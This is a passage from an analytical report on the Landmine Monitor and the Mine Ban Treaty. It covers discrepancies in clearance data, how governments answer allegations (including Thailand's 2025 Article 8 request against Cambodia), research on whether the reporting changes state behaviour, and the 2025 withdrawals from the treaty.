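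Members voting on a request depend heavily on what the applicant tells them. The Monitor gives them an outside assessment by comparing the remaining area with the recent pace of work and checking whether there is money for the plan. It found that the requests submitted in 2025 generally gave too little detail about the funding states had secured.

The assessment depends on the estimate of how much contaminated land remains. Somalia reported 122.9 km² of antipersonnel mine contamination under the treaty, but the answer to the Monitor's questionnaire gave 0.91 km², plus 4.5 km² where mines were mixed with other explosives. At its 2024 rate of clearance, Somalia would need about 180 years to clear the larger area, so surveys would have to remove nearly all of that land from the estimate. The Monitor placed Somalia in its lowest category, under 5 km², and considered its progress towards its October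 2027 deadline uncertain. Until Somalia resolves the discrepancy, other treaty members cannot tell whether it has nearly finished clearing its mines.

### The same year in *Clearing the Mines*

Mine Action Review published *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) for the same treaty meeting as the Monitor's 2025 edition. Its main figures, given in MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2025), differ from the Monitor's.

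| 2024 | *Landmine Monitor* | *Clearing the Mines* |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | States Parties with clearance deadlines | All countries and areas |
| Land cleared | 168.49 km² | 175.39 km² |
| Change from 2023 | Down 40% | Down 26% |
| Antipersonnel mines destroyed | 105,640 | 131,190 |

The two clearance figures look close partly because they cover different groups of countries. MAG puts the States Parties' share at almost 93 per cent, or about 163 km². For States Parties alone, the Monitor's figure is higher, and would be higher still if it included whatever land Afghanistan cleared but did not report separately.

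The projects disagree more about 2023. The percentages imply that *Clearing the Mines* counted about 237 km² cleared that year and the Monitor about 281 km². Cambodia is the most likely source of the 44 km² difference, because it dominated clearance in 2023 and then cut back sharply. *Clearing the Mines* attributes the global fall in 2024 largely to Cambodia. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), by contrast, says that nobody had given a satisfactory explanation for the decline, although the same edition shows Cambodia releasing 228 km² less than the year before.

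The gap in mines destroyed is more consistent. *Clearing the Mines* reports about a quarter more than the Monitor for 2024. For 2023, MAG's *Clearing the Mines 2024* (2024) reports nearly 200,000 mines and the Monitor reports 160,566, a gap of about the same size. A consistent gap suggests a difference in coverage or counting rules more than a mistake, but confirming this would require comparing the country tables line by line.

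*Clearing the Mines* reports that 162.88 km² of land was cleared and 115,453 mines were destroyed in 2025. Both figures were lower than in 2024. The Monitor's 2026 edition also found that states had cleared or released less land.

Agreement between the Monitor and Mine Action Review is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two projects share sources and funders. Mine Action Review's *The Siem Reap-Angkor Action Plan (SRAAP)* (2025), an assessment of the members' five-year plan, lists its sources as transparency reports, extension requests, official statements, and information from national authorities and clearance groups. The Monitor uses nearly all of these too. Canada, France, Norway and Switzerland fund both projects. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the assessment, also clears mines.

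Despite their overlap, Mine Action Review and the Monitor sometimes disagree on basic facts. According to Mine Action Review, ten of the 33 affected states it assessed had not filed a transparency report for 2024 by 1 November 2025. Ukraine was among the ten, yet the Monitor quotes from Ukraine's report for that year. The fault in the UN's online database in autumn 2025 may explain the discrepancy.

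Contacting operators directly could provide more independent evidence, but they don't always answer. For its Ukraine chapter, Mine Action Review asked several national demining operators for their 2024 data, and only one replied.

The number of contaminated countries also depends on the definition. The Monitor's 2025 edition counted at least 57 states and other areas with antipersonnel mines. The United Nations' 2025 report on mine action gave at least 58, citing *Clearing the Mines*. According to MAG, the Monitor's figure a year later was at least 65, but the wording had changed to places with "suspected or confirmed" contamination. Some of the eight additions may be countries where armed groups have recently laid improvised mines, and others may have been contaminated all along.

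## Getting governments and armed groups to answer

No government has to answer the Monitor, but many do, partly because each annual report comes out shortly before a conference that their diplomats attend alongside campaigners and the treaty's other members. The answers range from compliments to flat denial, and some questions go unanswered.

### Compliments and corrections

Governments have praised the Monitor generously, and Wareham collected examples in her chapter in Borrie and Martin Randin. Australia congratulated the campaign on "the most comprehensive and reliable source of information" about mines worldwide. Canada called the report "an annual citizen's companion to the Convention" and urged other governments to help pay for it. Governments outside the treaty praised it too. Georgia considered the report crucial to the goal of a mine-free world. Myanmar found it "impressive both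 in its scope and coverage", although the Monitor continued to report that Myanmar's army was laying mines.

Praise therefore does not reliably predict how a government will respond to criticism. The campaign thought Australia's national declaration on the treaty and its implementing law would both let Australian troops guard an ally's soldiers while those soldiers laid mines. The Monitor asked Australia what its forces had done alongside American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the campaign objected to the wording of the declaration and the law, but Australia had changed neither by 2006.

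Officials' use of the data is a better sign. Delegates draw on the Monitor's research for their national statements and for the declarations and action plans that treaty members adopt at their meetings. Thailand has recently cited it against Cambodia.

Some governments correct the record. In 2000 Australia told the Monitor that it had made antipersonnel mines until the early 1980s, which outsiders had not known. Ecuador and Nigeria, as described earlier, changed their accounts of their stocks after the campaign questioned them. None of the three was admitting a breach of the treaty, since Australia had stopped production long before the treaty existed and the treaty allowed Ecuador and Nigeria to keep mines for training. Governments probably find it much easier to correct an embarrassing fact than to admit a breach.

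### Denials and unanswered questions

A bare denial gives researchers nothing to check, but some governments have offered more. After signing the treaty but before ratifying it, Sudan answered allegations of mine use by describing how it was teaching its soldiers about the ban. This was evidence of the army's instructions but did not show whether soldiers followed them. Burundi, also a signatory at the time, several times invited the international community to send a fact-finding or verification mission. This is the most convincing kind of denial because a guilty government would risk exposure, unless it was confident that nobody would come.

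Zimbabwe's forces fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo beside Congolese troops who used mines, and the Monitor explained how that could break the treaty's ban on assisting. Zimbabwe's own law protects anyone in a joint operation whose conduct "did not amount to active participation" in a banned act. For years, the campaign repeatedly asked what "active participation" meant, and in 2006 Wareham reported that it was still seeking a definition. The campaign could have challenged a narrow definition, but because Zimbabwe gave none, it could only keep asking.

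Governments can also deny access to campaigners and researchers. Both groups regularly attend the destruction of stockpiles, sometimes after asking for an invitation, and by 2006 governments had turned away only a handful of them. These events show a government keeping its promise, so it has good reason to want observers there. It has less reason to let them visit a suspected minefield.

### Uganda's unpublished inquiry

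Uganda changed its answer several times in about two years. In its 2001 report, the Monitor accused Ugandan forces of using antipersonnel mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2000 and 2001, particularly in the June 2000 battle for Kisangani. Uganda denied the charge, which was as serious as any the Monitor could make because Uganda was a State Party.

In September 2001 Uganda accepted the campaign's suggestion of a full investigation. In February 2002, at an informal meeting between the members' annual conferences, it told the other governments that a joint commission with Rwanda would examine the mine allegations. The commission was already investigating the conduct of the fighting in the Congo. The arrangement was odd because Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other in Kisangani, which gave each army a motive to expose the other, though both also had things to hide.

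The campaign heard nothing more in public for the next nineteen months. In September 2003 it said it was disappointed, and Uganda replied that the investigation was complete and its report would remain secret.

Uganda would have benefited from publishing a report that cleared it, so the decision to withhold the report is evidence against the government. That evidence is slight, because the commission was examining the fighting as a whole and may have found other things that neither army wanted to publish. The Monitor could not tell why the report was withheld, and its own finding was not definite.

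The promise of an inquiry served Uganda better than its denial had, because it gave other governments a reason to wait. By the time Uganda ruled out publication, the battle was more than three years old. Wareham could not establish what, if anything, the other members had done about the allegations. Any of them could have sent Uganda a formal Request for Clarification under Article 8, but none did. She observed that mine use would have been one of many Ugandan violations of international law in the Congo, which may explain the inaction. Governments with any influence in Kampala probably had more serious complaints to raise.

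### Angola's open admission

Angola signed the treaty in December 1997 but continued to use mines in its civil war, as its officials admitted many times before the peace agreements of April 2002. The treaty did not fully bind Angola until it ratified, so the campaign relied on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That article forbids a state that has signed a treaty from defeating the treaty's object and purpose, which Angola clearly did by laying mines.

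The campaign publicised Angola's conduct in the media, condemned it at the members' meetings and urged other governments to put pressure on the Angolan government. Wareham considered this "naming and shaming" one of the campaign's most powerful tools, but conceded that Angola showed its limits. Angola ratified the treaty in July 2002, three months after the war ended, which suggests that the end of the war influenced its policy more than the publicity did.

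Shaming works on a government that wants others to believe it has stopped laying mines. Angola had already said openly that it was still laying them. Its army thought mines were useful against an enemy that also laid them, and the government intended to continue. Its admission therefore meant something very different from Yemen's, which concerned a previous government's troops.

### From a published finding to a government's letter

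The Monitor's staff usually begin by writing privately to an accused government to offer it a right of reply. The campaign can then use the annual report to raise the matter in public. The report's release date determines how long delegates have to read it and get instructions from their capitals before the debate on compliance. They had three days in 2025 and nine in 2026.

The researchers also take findings to the countries concerned. *Mainland Southeast Asia in the Landmine Monitor Global Report 2026* (2026), a notice from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Thailand, announced a talk in Bangkok two days after the Geneva launch. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, the Monitor's senior researcher for the region, was to present its regional findings. Journalists there could question him a week before the Thai and Cambodian delegations spoke in Geneva.

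The campaign speaks from the floor at the meetings and at the informal sessions between them. Ecuador first had to explain its figure for training mines at these informal sessions, and Uganda announced its inquiry there. Governments make few decisions at these sessions, but an accused government must either respond or stay silent while others watch. Uganda also used them to look cooperative, so an answer from the floor is worth little unless somebody follows it up.

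For the treaty's first fifteen years, that was nobody's particular job. In 2014 the members created a group of governments to do it.

### The compliance committee

The Committee on Cooperative Compliance has five member governments, which in June 2025 were Japan (the chair), Belgium, Cambodia, Germany and Peru. Its *Preliminary Observations* (2025) set out its mandate, which is to consider "objectively and informally" whether a concern about mine use or another banned activity is potentially credible. If so, the committee tries to clarify the matter with the government concerned, suggests steps that government could take, and reports to meetings of the treaty's members. It cannot inspect anything or order anyone to reply.

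Much of its work is routine. In March 2025 it wrote to all 164 members to remind them of the deadline for transparency reports, and to 43 of them to ask about the national laws that Article 9 requires. It was also dealing with alleged mine use in Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen.

The committee acts on what non-governmental organisations publish. It wrote to ask Ukraine how the government would investigate 24 days after Human Rights Watch published its Izium report, and Ukraine replied within a month. The committee has continued the correspondence since then. It met Ukraine's ambassador in Geneva twice in the first half of 2025, when it also asked about mines the United States had transferred. In the Uganda case, the campaign seems to have asked nearly all the questions.

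Its record with Sudan is less encouraging. In 2011 and 2012 the ICBL reported allegations that both the Sudanese army and SPLA-N rebels had laid mines. Sudan set up an investigation board made up mainly of non-governmental organisations but supervised by the state's mine action centre. Sudan has been in dialogue with the committee since December 2014. In October 2015 investigators visited two of the areas concerned, Kalimo and Balila, and found that the army had laid no new mines. A separate internal report reached the same conclusion about a third area, Hegaleg.

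But the board never reached Jebel Kowa, Heiban or Troji, where there were also allegations, because of the fighting and because the government did not control them. In November 2023 Sudan told the members that nothing had changed. The inquiry has cleared the army only in the places where the government could take people, several years after the events.

By mid-2025, Yemen had admitted a violation, though its military court proceedings had stopped. Ukraine was investigating, and Sudan denied the allegations against its army. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance ended its account of each case with almost the same sentence, saying that it appreciated the government's engagement and looked forward to more. Under its mandate, the committee presents such observations when a concern is credible. This implies that it took the allegations against Sudan and Ukraine seriously, but it never says so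 directly in its entries on them.

The committee is polite because governments that can walk away are more likely to keep talking to a committee that doesn't condemn them. It also leaves a dated public record of what each government promised, which the Monitor can quote. But the committee has no way to bring a case to an end, so a government can stay in good standing for a decade by replying courteously and citing the security situation, which has been terrible in Sudan and Yemen.

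### Thailand invokes Article 8

On 16 July 2025 a mine severed the ankle of a Thai soldier on patrol near a disputed stretch of the Cambodian border. Reuters' *Landmines that sparked Thai-Cambodia clash were likely newly laid, experts say* (2025) describes the explosion as a catalyst for five days of fighting, which ended in a US-brokered ceasefire. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new PMN-2s, a Soviet-designed antipersonnel mine already common in parts of Cambodia. Both countries belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, but Cambodia had more to lose than most members. It had presided over their review conference the previous November, and the treaty's current five-year plan is named after Siem Reap and Angkor in Cambodia.

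On 24 July Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs instructed its ambassador in New York to send the UN Secretary-General a request for clarification from Cambodia under Article 8, paragraph 2. No member had used this procedure in the 26 years since the treaty entered into force. Thailand also tried the milder procedure in paragraph 1, asking the president of the next annual meeting to address the matter through consultation.

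Secretary-General António Guterres replied on 31 July that he was ready to help pass on the request, and invited Thailand to send more information. In a letter of 22 August, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported two more explosions after the ceasefire, on 9 and 12 August. Six days later, the Thai ambassador met Guterres to present evidence (Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Thailand presents evidence on Cambodia's landmine use to UN Secretary-General*, 2025).

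Cambodia answered through several channels. Ly Thuch, a senior official of its mine action authority, met the treaty's president and the compliance committee online and called the charges "baseless", according to *Cambodia Reaffirms Commitment to Ottawa Convention*, a report by the Cambodian state news agency AKP. Cambodia was one of the committee's five members that year, so the committee could hardly examine the case credibly unless Cambodia stepped aside.

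Cambodia also sent a formal clarification through the Secretary-General, as the treaty required. The Thai foreign minister complained that the clarification did not address the specific incidents, according to The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*. The Delegation of Thailand (2025) told the annual meeting on 4 December that it had formally expressed its dissatisfaction three days earlier and had asked about two further incidents.

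By then, 130 days had passed since Thailand's first letter. An accused state formally has 28 days to answer. The process probably took longer because the 28 days start only when the accused state receives the request, and the Secretary-General had first asked Thailand for more material. A procedure of this kind should set a time limit for passing the request on, as well as for answering it.

### The evidence on each side

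At the December meeting, Thailand relied on two main pieces of evidence. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said observers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had confirmed that the mines were freshly laid. It also said it had video of Cambodian personnel training to lay PMN-2s. The observers' finding matters more, because the video, if genuine, shows that Cambodian troops had the mines and knew how to use them but doesn't connect those troops to a particular explosion.

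The Delegation of Cambodia replied that the incidents took place on Cambodian territory, as defined by maps made under treaties of 1904 and 1907. It also called the evidence "entirely unilateral", because Thailand had not let Cambodia or neutral experts visit the sites. The territorial argument is no defence, because the ban also applies on a member's own territory. The complaint about access is much stronger. The ASEAN observers' visit only partly answers it, because Cambodia later objected that Thailand had chosen which places and objects they saw.

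Cambodia's other explanation was that the mines were old. In February 2026 its mine action authority repeated that Cambodia had laid no new mines and that decades of war had left the border contaminated, according to AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026). There are certainly old mines there. When another Thai soldier lost a foot on 29 July 2026, during a survey of a suspected minefield, the Thai army called it an accident, according to *Thailand and Cambodia maintain an uneasy ceasefire* (2026), a note by the risk consultancy RANE. This also helps Thailand a little, since it suggests that the army does not automatically blame Cambodia for every explosion. But a second ceasefire was in place by then, and Thailand had a reason to avoid raising tensions.

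Mine Action Review's *Thailand* reports that mines Thailand blames on Cambodia injured 13 soldiers between July 2025 and February 2026. On the public evidence, Cambodian forces probably laid at least some of those mines. They had the opportunity and a reason to hinder Thai patrols, and outside specialists also thought the mines were new. But Thailand handled nearly all the evidence before anyone else saw it.

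### A mission that both sides say they want

The Nation's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban* reported that in December 2025 the Thai foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, asked the Secretary-General to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. He argued that this would take the politics out of the dispute. Fighting broke out again that month, and the two governments agreed to another ceasefire on 27 December.

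A year later Cambodia made a similar offer. According to CEN's *កម្ពុជា បដិសេធការចោទប្រកាន់ដដែលៗរបស់ថៃ* (2026), a Khmer-language news report, the Cambodian delegation told the annual meeting on 3 December 2026 that it would cooperate with any fact-finding mission under Article 8. It also offered a joint investigation with Thailand, ASEAN observers and independent experts. More than sixteen months after Thailand's first letter, both governments were still calling for independent investigators, which suggests the members had not sent any.

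Neither government needed to wait for the other. Under Article 8, the Secretary-General can use his good offices to help clarify an allegation, but the members decide whether to authorise a mission. The accused state can also invite a mission to its territory at any time without a vote, so Cambodia could have turned its offer into an invitation. Thailand could have opened the explosion sites to neutral experts without any decision in Geneva.

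The procedure also fits this dispute badly. The drafters gave a mission access to places that the accused state controls because they assumed the evidence would be there. Here the depots and the soldiers are on the Cambodian side, but Thailand controls the sites of the explosions. The Delegation of Thailand itself remarked that the drafters had not been thinking of mines in another member's territory. A useful mission would therefore need the consent of both countries, and each would want to settle where the experts could go before it agreed.

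Cambodia now argues that Thailand has had sole control of the sites and the evidence for nearly a year or longer, and that this may have compromised them. That argument gets stronger every month, so delay hurts whichever side is telling the truth, regardless of who is responsible for it.

### What the Monitor could add

The 2025 edition reported Thailand's allegation of new mine-laying and Cambodia's denial without deciding between them. According to ABC News, the 2026 edition found evidence of new mine use in the border region but attributed it only to "unconfirmed actors".

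Thailand cited the Monitor's evidence of new mine use in support of its case. Cambodia answered, correctly, that the Monitor had not identified who laid the mines. But the evidence is hard to reconcile with Cambodia's explanation that the mines were left over from earlier wars. If the Monitor is right, Cambodia needs to explain at least some of the explosions differently, for example by saying that somebody else laid the mines.

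The Monitor could not investigate much further, because the sites lie in a military zone between two armies and it cannot make either government open its depots. It could still assess each explosion separately and publish how strong it thinks the evidence is that mines were laid recently. That would give any future mission a starting point and make it harder for either side to defend its whole case by citing the one or two incidents that suit it best.

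One government used Article 8 to obtain a formal answer that the accused government was legally bound to give, which the Monitor could never do. The answer did not satisfy the government that had asked for it, and the dispute went back to statements from the floor.

### Armed groups that accept inspection

None of these mechanisms applies to armed groups, yet they lay a large share of new mines. Human Rights Watch reported that the Monitor's 2025 edition recorded mine use by such groups in at least 13 countries.

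Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000 by people from the campaign against mines, offers these groups a substitute, the Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders sign it to renounce antipersonnel mines completely and promise to cooperate in clearing mines and helping victims. Geneva's cantonal government keeps the signed copy. The deed defines a mine by its effect, as campaigners had wanted the treaty to do, so it also covers antivehicle mines sensitive enough for a person to set off.

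The signatories also agree to provide information and reports, and to let Geneva Call and organisations working with it visit and inspect anywhere mines may be present. Geneva Call may publicise whether they have kept their commitments. In 2009 it sent a team to the southern Philippines to investigate allegations that the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a signatory, had used mines. The Monitor has no comparable right to carry out inspections in any State Party.

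Many armed groups sign the deed because they want recognition, or at least to look more responsible than the government they are fighting, although the deed states that signing does not change their legal status. A signature can also remove a government's excuse for keeping mines. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army signed in 2001, two years before the government in Khartoum ratified the treaty.

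The arrangement works only with groups that care what outsiders think of them. The jihadist groups in the Sahel have not signed. Geneva Call also needs access to the groups. A government that regards a group as terrorists may refuse to let inspectors cross its territory, even when the group has agreed to the visit and the government itself has accused the group of laying mines.

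## Judging whether the reporting changes what states do

Like Geneva Call, the Monitor depends on concern for reputation, in its case among governments. It is hard to tell how much that concern changes what governments do, as opposed to what they write to Geneva. The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999 and the Monitor published its first report nine weeks later, so member states have almost never been bound by the treaty without the Monitor reporting on them. If fewer governments laid mines after 1999, the treaty alone might be the reason.

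### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a government that changed its conduct after a query from the Monitor and had no other obvious reason to. Ecuador's cut in its training mines comes closest. Most of the other known responses are changes in paperwork, and people who worked on the Monitor chose which ones to write about. They had little reason to describe queries that governments ignored. A fairer test would follow every query sent in one year to its outcome, including those that got no reply.

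The Monitor covers every country, so comparing treaty members with non-members can show, at best, the effect of the treaty. Any difference between the two groups is probably due more to the treaty, or to the kind of state that joins it, than to the reporting. States that had no use for mines were presumably the most willing to join.

Comparing treaties with and without a monitor is difficult because good matches are scarce. A second landmine treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, restricts mines without banning them. India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States belong to it but have not joined the treaty banning mines. Membership did not stop Russia from laying at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine. But these states' conduct is weak evidence of the Monitor's effect, because they chose the weaker treaty to keep their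 mines and the Monitor reports on them too.

The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks inspectors and has never had a civil-society monitor on this scale. Its members agreed to exchange declarations every year, but in most years fewer than half have done so. In the Mine Ban Treaty, 96 per cent of members had filed their initial report by 2005. The difference may suggest that monitoring encourages states to report, though the mine reports are a legal duty, the biological declarations are only a political promise, and an initial report takes much less work than an annual one.

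The decline of the Monitor's research network would allow a better test, though nobody seems to have tried it. The network shrank from more than a hundred country researchers to a dozen or so, and different countries must have lost theirs at different times. If local researchers make a difference, governments should have filed later and less detailed reports after losing one than similar governments did in countries that still had one. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that the Monitor first gave up researchers in countries where little was happening.

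At least some statistical studies of compliance use data from the Monitor's reports. A country that the Monitor watches less closely will look more compliant in those data, so researchers could mistake weaker monitoring for better behaviour.

### Falling use and its reversal

The long-run figures were impressive until recently. Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) cites the first Monitor report's estimate of more than 250 million antipersonnel mines in the arsenals of 108 countries. Treaty members have since destroyed over 55 million. Some of the rest of the apparent fall comes only from better information. When China gave the Monitor a figure in 2014, the estimate of its stockpile dropped by at least 105 million, nearly twice the number all members have destroyed.

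The record on use is clearer. According to Landmine Monitor (2015), the Monitor had no confirmed case of a member's armed forces using antipersonnel mines from 1999 until its 2013 edition, which confirmed use by Yemen. Confirmation usually requires an admission or very good access, so some cases may have gone unconfirmed, but widespread mine-laying by members would have been hard to miss. Use by governments outside the treaty was lowest in 2018. Counter-IED Report's *Strong global mine ban norm marred by improvised mines trend*, which reproduces the Monitor's announcement of its 2019 edition, names Myanmar as the only government that used mines that year. The announcement called the treaty probably the most successful disarmament and humanitarian treaty ever.

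By mid-2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) listed Russia, Myanmar and, based on recent reports, North Korea as current users outside the treaty. The 2025 edition added Iran and one treaty member, Ukraine.

Campaigners also cite the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution in favour of the treaty as a sign of support. It passed by 142 votes to none in 1997, with 18 abstentions, and by 173 to one in 2024, with 14 abstentions. But 28 more states voted in 2024 than in 1997, and this accounts for nearly all of the 31 extra votes in favour, rather than states changing their position. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines identifies 13 states that had abstained every year since 1997. In 2024, twelve of them abstained again and Russia voted against.

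A government risks very little by voting for the resolution. More than a dozen countries voted for it before joining the treaty, including Estonia and Finland, which have both now left. In October 2024 Finland signed a Nordic statement reaffirming its commitment to the treaty, and less than six months later its prime minister announced preparations to withdraw.

### What scholars have found

Adam Bower, in *Norms without the Great Powers*, makes the best-known case that the treaty changed behaviour beyond its membership. He chose the mine ban as a hard test because the leading military powers had rejected it. He argues that a treaty creates social expectations that put pressure on states whether or not they have joined, and he finds widespread changes in conduct among members and non-members, including the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* of his later book reports a more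 qualified conclusion. Some non-members have partly adapted to the ban, and some of these try to get around it with alternative rules that limit when they may still use mines.

The American record supports him up to a point. According to Abramson, the United States never joined the treaty, yet it used the banned mines only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. A government that ignored the norm would hardly have behaved that way for so long. But on 2 December 2025, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the previous administration's restrictions. His memo lets commanders decide where and when to deploy "non-persistent" mines, which deactivate after a time but which the treaty still bans. A single memo could remove the restrictions because the United States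 had no treaty obligation to keep them.

Bower's evidence concerns the treaty, so it cannot show how much pressure came from the legal text and how much came from yearly reports on who was respecting it.

*Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) bears more directly on publicity. It examines how governments came to adopt the mine treaty in 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty in 2008. Petrova found that both bans spread early on because some states wanted to be seen as leaders and campaigners praised them for it, whereas the usual account is that campaigners shamed the laggards and other governments copied their peers. She argues that even opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped.

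Her findings cover the period before the Monitor's work began. The network formed after governments had adopted the first treaty, and it took on cluster munitions only after they had adopted the second. Praise may also be better at getting a government to sign a treaty than at getting it to spend money on destroying its mines years later. Still, her work suggests that the Monitor's lists of states that have finished destroying their stockpiles could matter as much as its lists of violators.

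A 2018 study by Gleditsch, Hug, Schubiger and Wucherpfennig raises doubts about whether the treaty changes what governments do. It modelled how governments and the armed groups fighting them influence each other's decisions to renounce mines, and tested the model against data on both. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, a government's earlier non-use of mines may explain both why it signed the treaty and why it then complied. In that case, signing would have formalised a decision the government had already made. Among armed groups, however, a signed pledge did appear to reduce mine use.

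The difference could mean that pledges work better on groups that badly want recognition. Geneva Call's right to inspect its signatories may also matter, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of inspection, and groups that were ready to stop may have been more willing to sign.

In *Examining the Effectiveness of International Landmine Regimes*, Bryden (2010) compared the ban with Amended Protocol II because he thought the literature had neglected whether either worked. He noted considerable scepticism among people in mine action about the practical effects of both. Ozturk compared the United States, Turkey and Cuba, where the campaign had failed to move governments, and tested whether the level of crisis each state faced and the norm's impact at home could explain the failure. The level of crisis has since become the obvious variable to examine in Europe.

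None of these studies measures the Monitor's effect. Together with the individual cases, they make it likely that the treaty restrained some governments and that the reporting improved declarations and the handling of training stocks, both of which had little military importance. There is no well-documented case, in Uganda, Angola or elsewhere, in which the reporting stopped a government at war from laying mines it wanted to lay.

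### The military-utility objection

If armies had little use for antipersonnel mines, neither the treaty nor the Monitor had to overcome much resistance. Some of the best evidence that armies had little use for them comes from countries that have now left the treaty. In January 2024 the Latvian armed forces assessed their country's membership and advised against leaving. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, told Latvian television that far more efficient weapons existed. He called mines a small addition to other obstacles, ineffective against mechanised infantry, and said watching minefields around the clock would take a lot of people in peacetime. In December 2024 Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that his forces could defend the country without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not see the mines as a critical capability.

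The International Campaign to Ban Landmines quotes all three assessments to show how abruptly the governments changed course. It says the Latvian and Estonian assessments were made within a year of the decision to leave, but the Latvian one was made 14 months earlier.

The assessments are good evidence that the treaty did little to weaken these armies, but weaker evidence that mines are useless. The Finns also wrote that they had adapted their operations to existing agreements, and Kalniņš said that Latvia had been deliberately working towards other weapons. An army that has spent years planning, buying and training without mines will need them less, so the treaty may have caused some of their low military value.

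The arsenals of 1999 also weaken the objection. Armies in 108 countries had bought and stored these weapons, and many governments then paid to destroy them.

The war in Ukraine has made mines look more useful, but much of the discussion doesn't separate antipersonnel mines, which a person can set off, from antivehicle mines, which remain legal under the treaty. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, describes how mines have shaped the battlefield there and explains that its tactical discussion also covers antivehicle mines. A minefield that stops a column of tanks doesn't by itself justify antipersonnel mines, although soldiers often lay the two types together to make clearance harder.

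The most plausible account is that the military value of mines depends on the threat a state faces. Between 1999 and 2022 that value was low for most members, so they gave up little by complying, and mild embarrassment could be enough to make them do so. After 2022, states next to Russia had to give up much more to comply.

### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security. The Finnish government had completed a review of the question in March but did not publish it.

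Article 20 of the treaty lets a member leave six months after it notifies the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, with a full explanation of its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. Each of the five governments took the decision through its parliament and then notified the UN.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
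|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Until then, every European Union member and every NATO country except the United States had belonged to the treaty. Now 22 of the EU's 27 members and 26 of NATO's 32 belong to it.

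In November 2025 the treaty had 166 members, including five that were leaving. Their departure reduced the total to 161, and Lebanon's accession raised it to the 162 that MAG reported a year later. MAG also lists the Marshall Islands and Tonga as recent members, but they had joined earlier in 2025 and were already included in the 166. They were the first states to join since December 2017. If states are counted the same way, 35 are now outside the treaty.

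Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, the government gave notice on 6 September, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, less than two weeks before the ministers' statement on mines. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, so it would have to buy or make some before it could use them. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov 2026) reported in August 2026 that threats of new procurement and proliferation of the weapons had arisen.

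### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because Article 20 would have kept it bound until the end of the war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. Legislation that month described the suspension as lasting until the war with Russia ended, and listed criteria for deciding when that was.

Ukraine bases its legal argument on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state can, in narrow conditions, withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. Ukraine says it relied on those assurances when it signed the mine ban, and that the Russian invasion removed them.

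The Monitor disputes this. Its 2025 edition takes most of its legal case from an analysis by Human Rights Watch, and some of the arguments are stronger than others. One is that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention makes Article 62 inapplicable in armed conflict. This seems to overstate Article 73, which provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from an outbreak of hostilities, and so leaves open whether Article 62 applies.

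The argument from the mine treaty itself is much stronger. Members promised never to use the weapon "under any circumstances", and agreed to make no reservations and not to withdraw during a war. The drafters had war in mind, so it can hardly count as an unforeseen change. Ukraine also went on accepting the treaty for eleven years after Russia broke the 1994 assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014, which counts against Ukraine's case.

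### How the other members reacted

At least 22 member states expressed deep concern about the withdrawals at the treaty's informal meetings in June 2025, as did the African Group. António Guterres said he was "gravely concerned" and launched a global campaign for humanitarian disarmament. The Monitor nevertheless described the public reaction to the year's events as relatively muted. That is debatable in terms of numbers, because the objectors made up roughly 40 per cent of the treaty's membership when its African members are included. However, a joint statement commits each government to very little.

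States responded formally at the annual meeting in December. According to Abramson, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the departing states, while others rejected any claim that the weapons were militarily useful. The final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

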